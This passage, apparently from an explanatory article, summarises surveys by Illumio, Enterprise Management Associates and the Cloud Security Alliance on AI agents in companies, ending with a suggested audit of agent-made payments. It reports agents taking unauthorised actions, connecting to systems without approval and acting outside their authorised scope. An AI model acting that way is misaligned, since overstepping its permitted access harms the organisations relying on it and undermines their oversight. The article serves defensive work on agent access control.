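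Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports that about three-quarters of respondents had experienced at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. 24% had seen AI produce or trigger an unauthorised action, and 26% had seen an agent or tool connect to a system without security approval. Although 69% thought that limiting AI's access mattered more than predicting every threat, only 25% named an explicit definition of permitted actions as one of their two main controls, making it the least-chosen control.

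The research firm Enterprise Management Associates found a similar gap in a survey for Cequence, which sells protection for AI agents. Of the IT and security leaders surveyed, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% set up agents with least privilege. According to TechInformed, the survey covered 202 decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. An agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access for 65% of respondents, with 29% reporting a measurable impact and 36% a near miss.

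The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026 and found that more than two-thirds of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. Aembit, which sells access controls for software and agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

All three sponsors benefit if companies worry about their agents, and the answers are respondents' impressions, not test results. Large companies may also have different problems from a firm with one agent. The gaps within each survey are still informative because the same people sounded much less secure when asked more specific questions. The purchasing firm's owner can do a specific check by picking ten of last month's payments at random and trying to trace each to an invoice, a tool call and any approval it needed. If even one can't be traced, the log needs fixing before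 the agent gets more authority.
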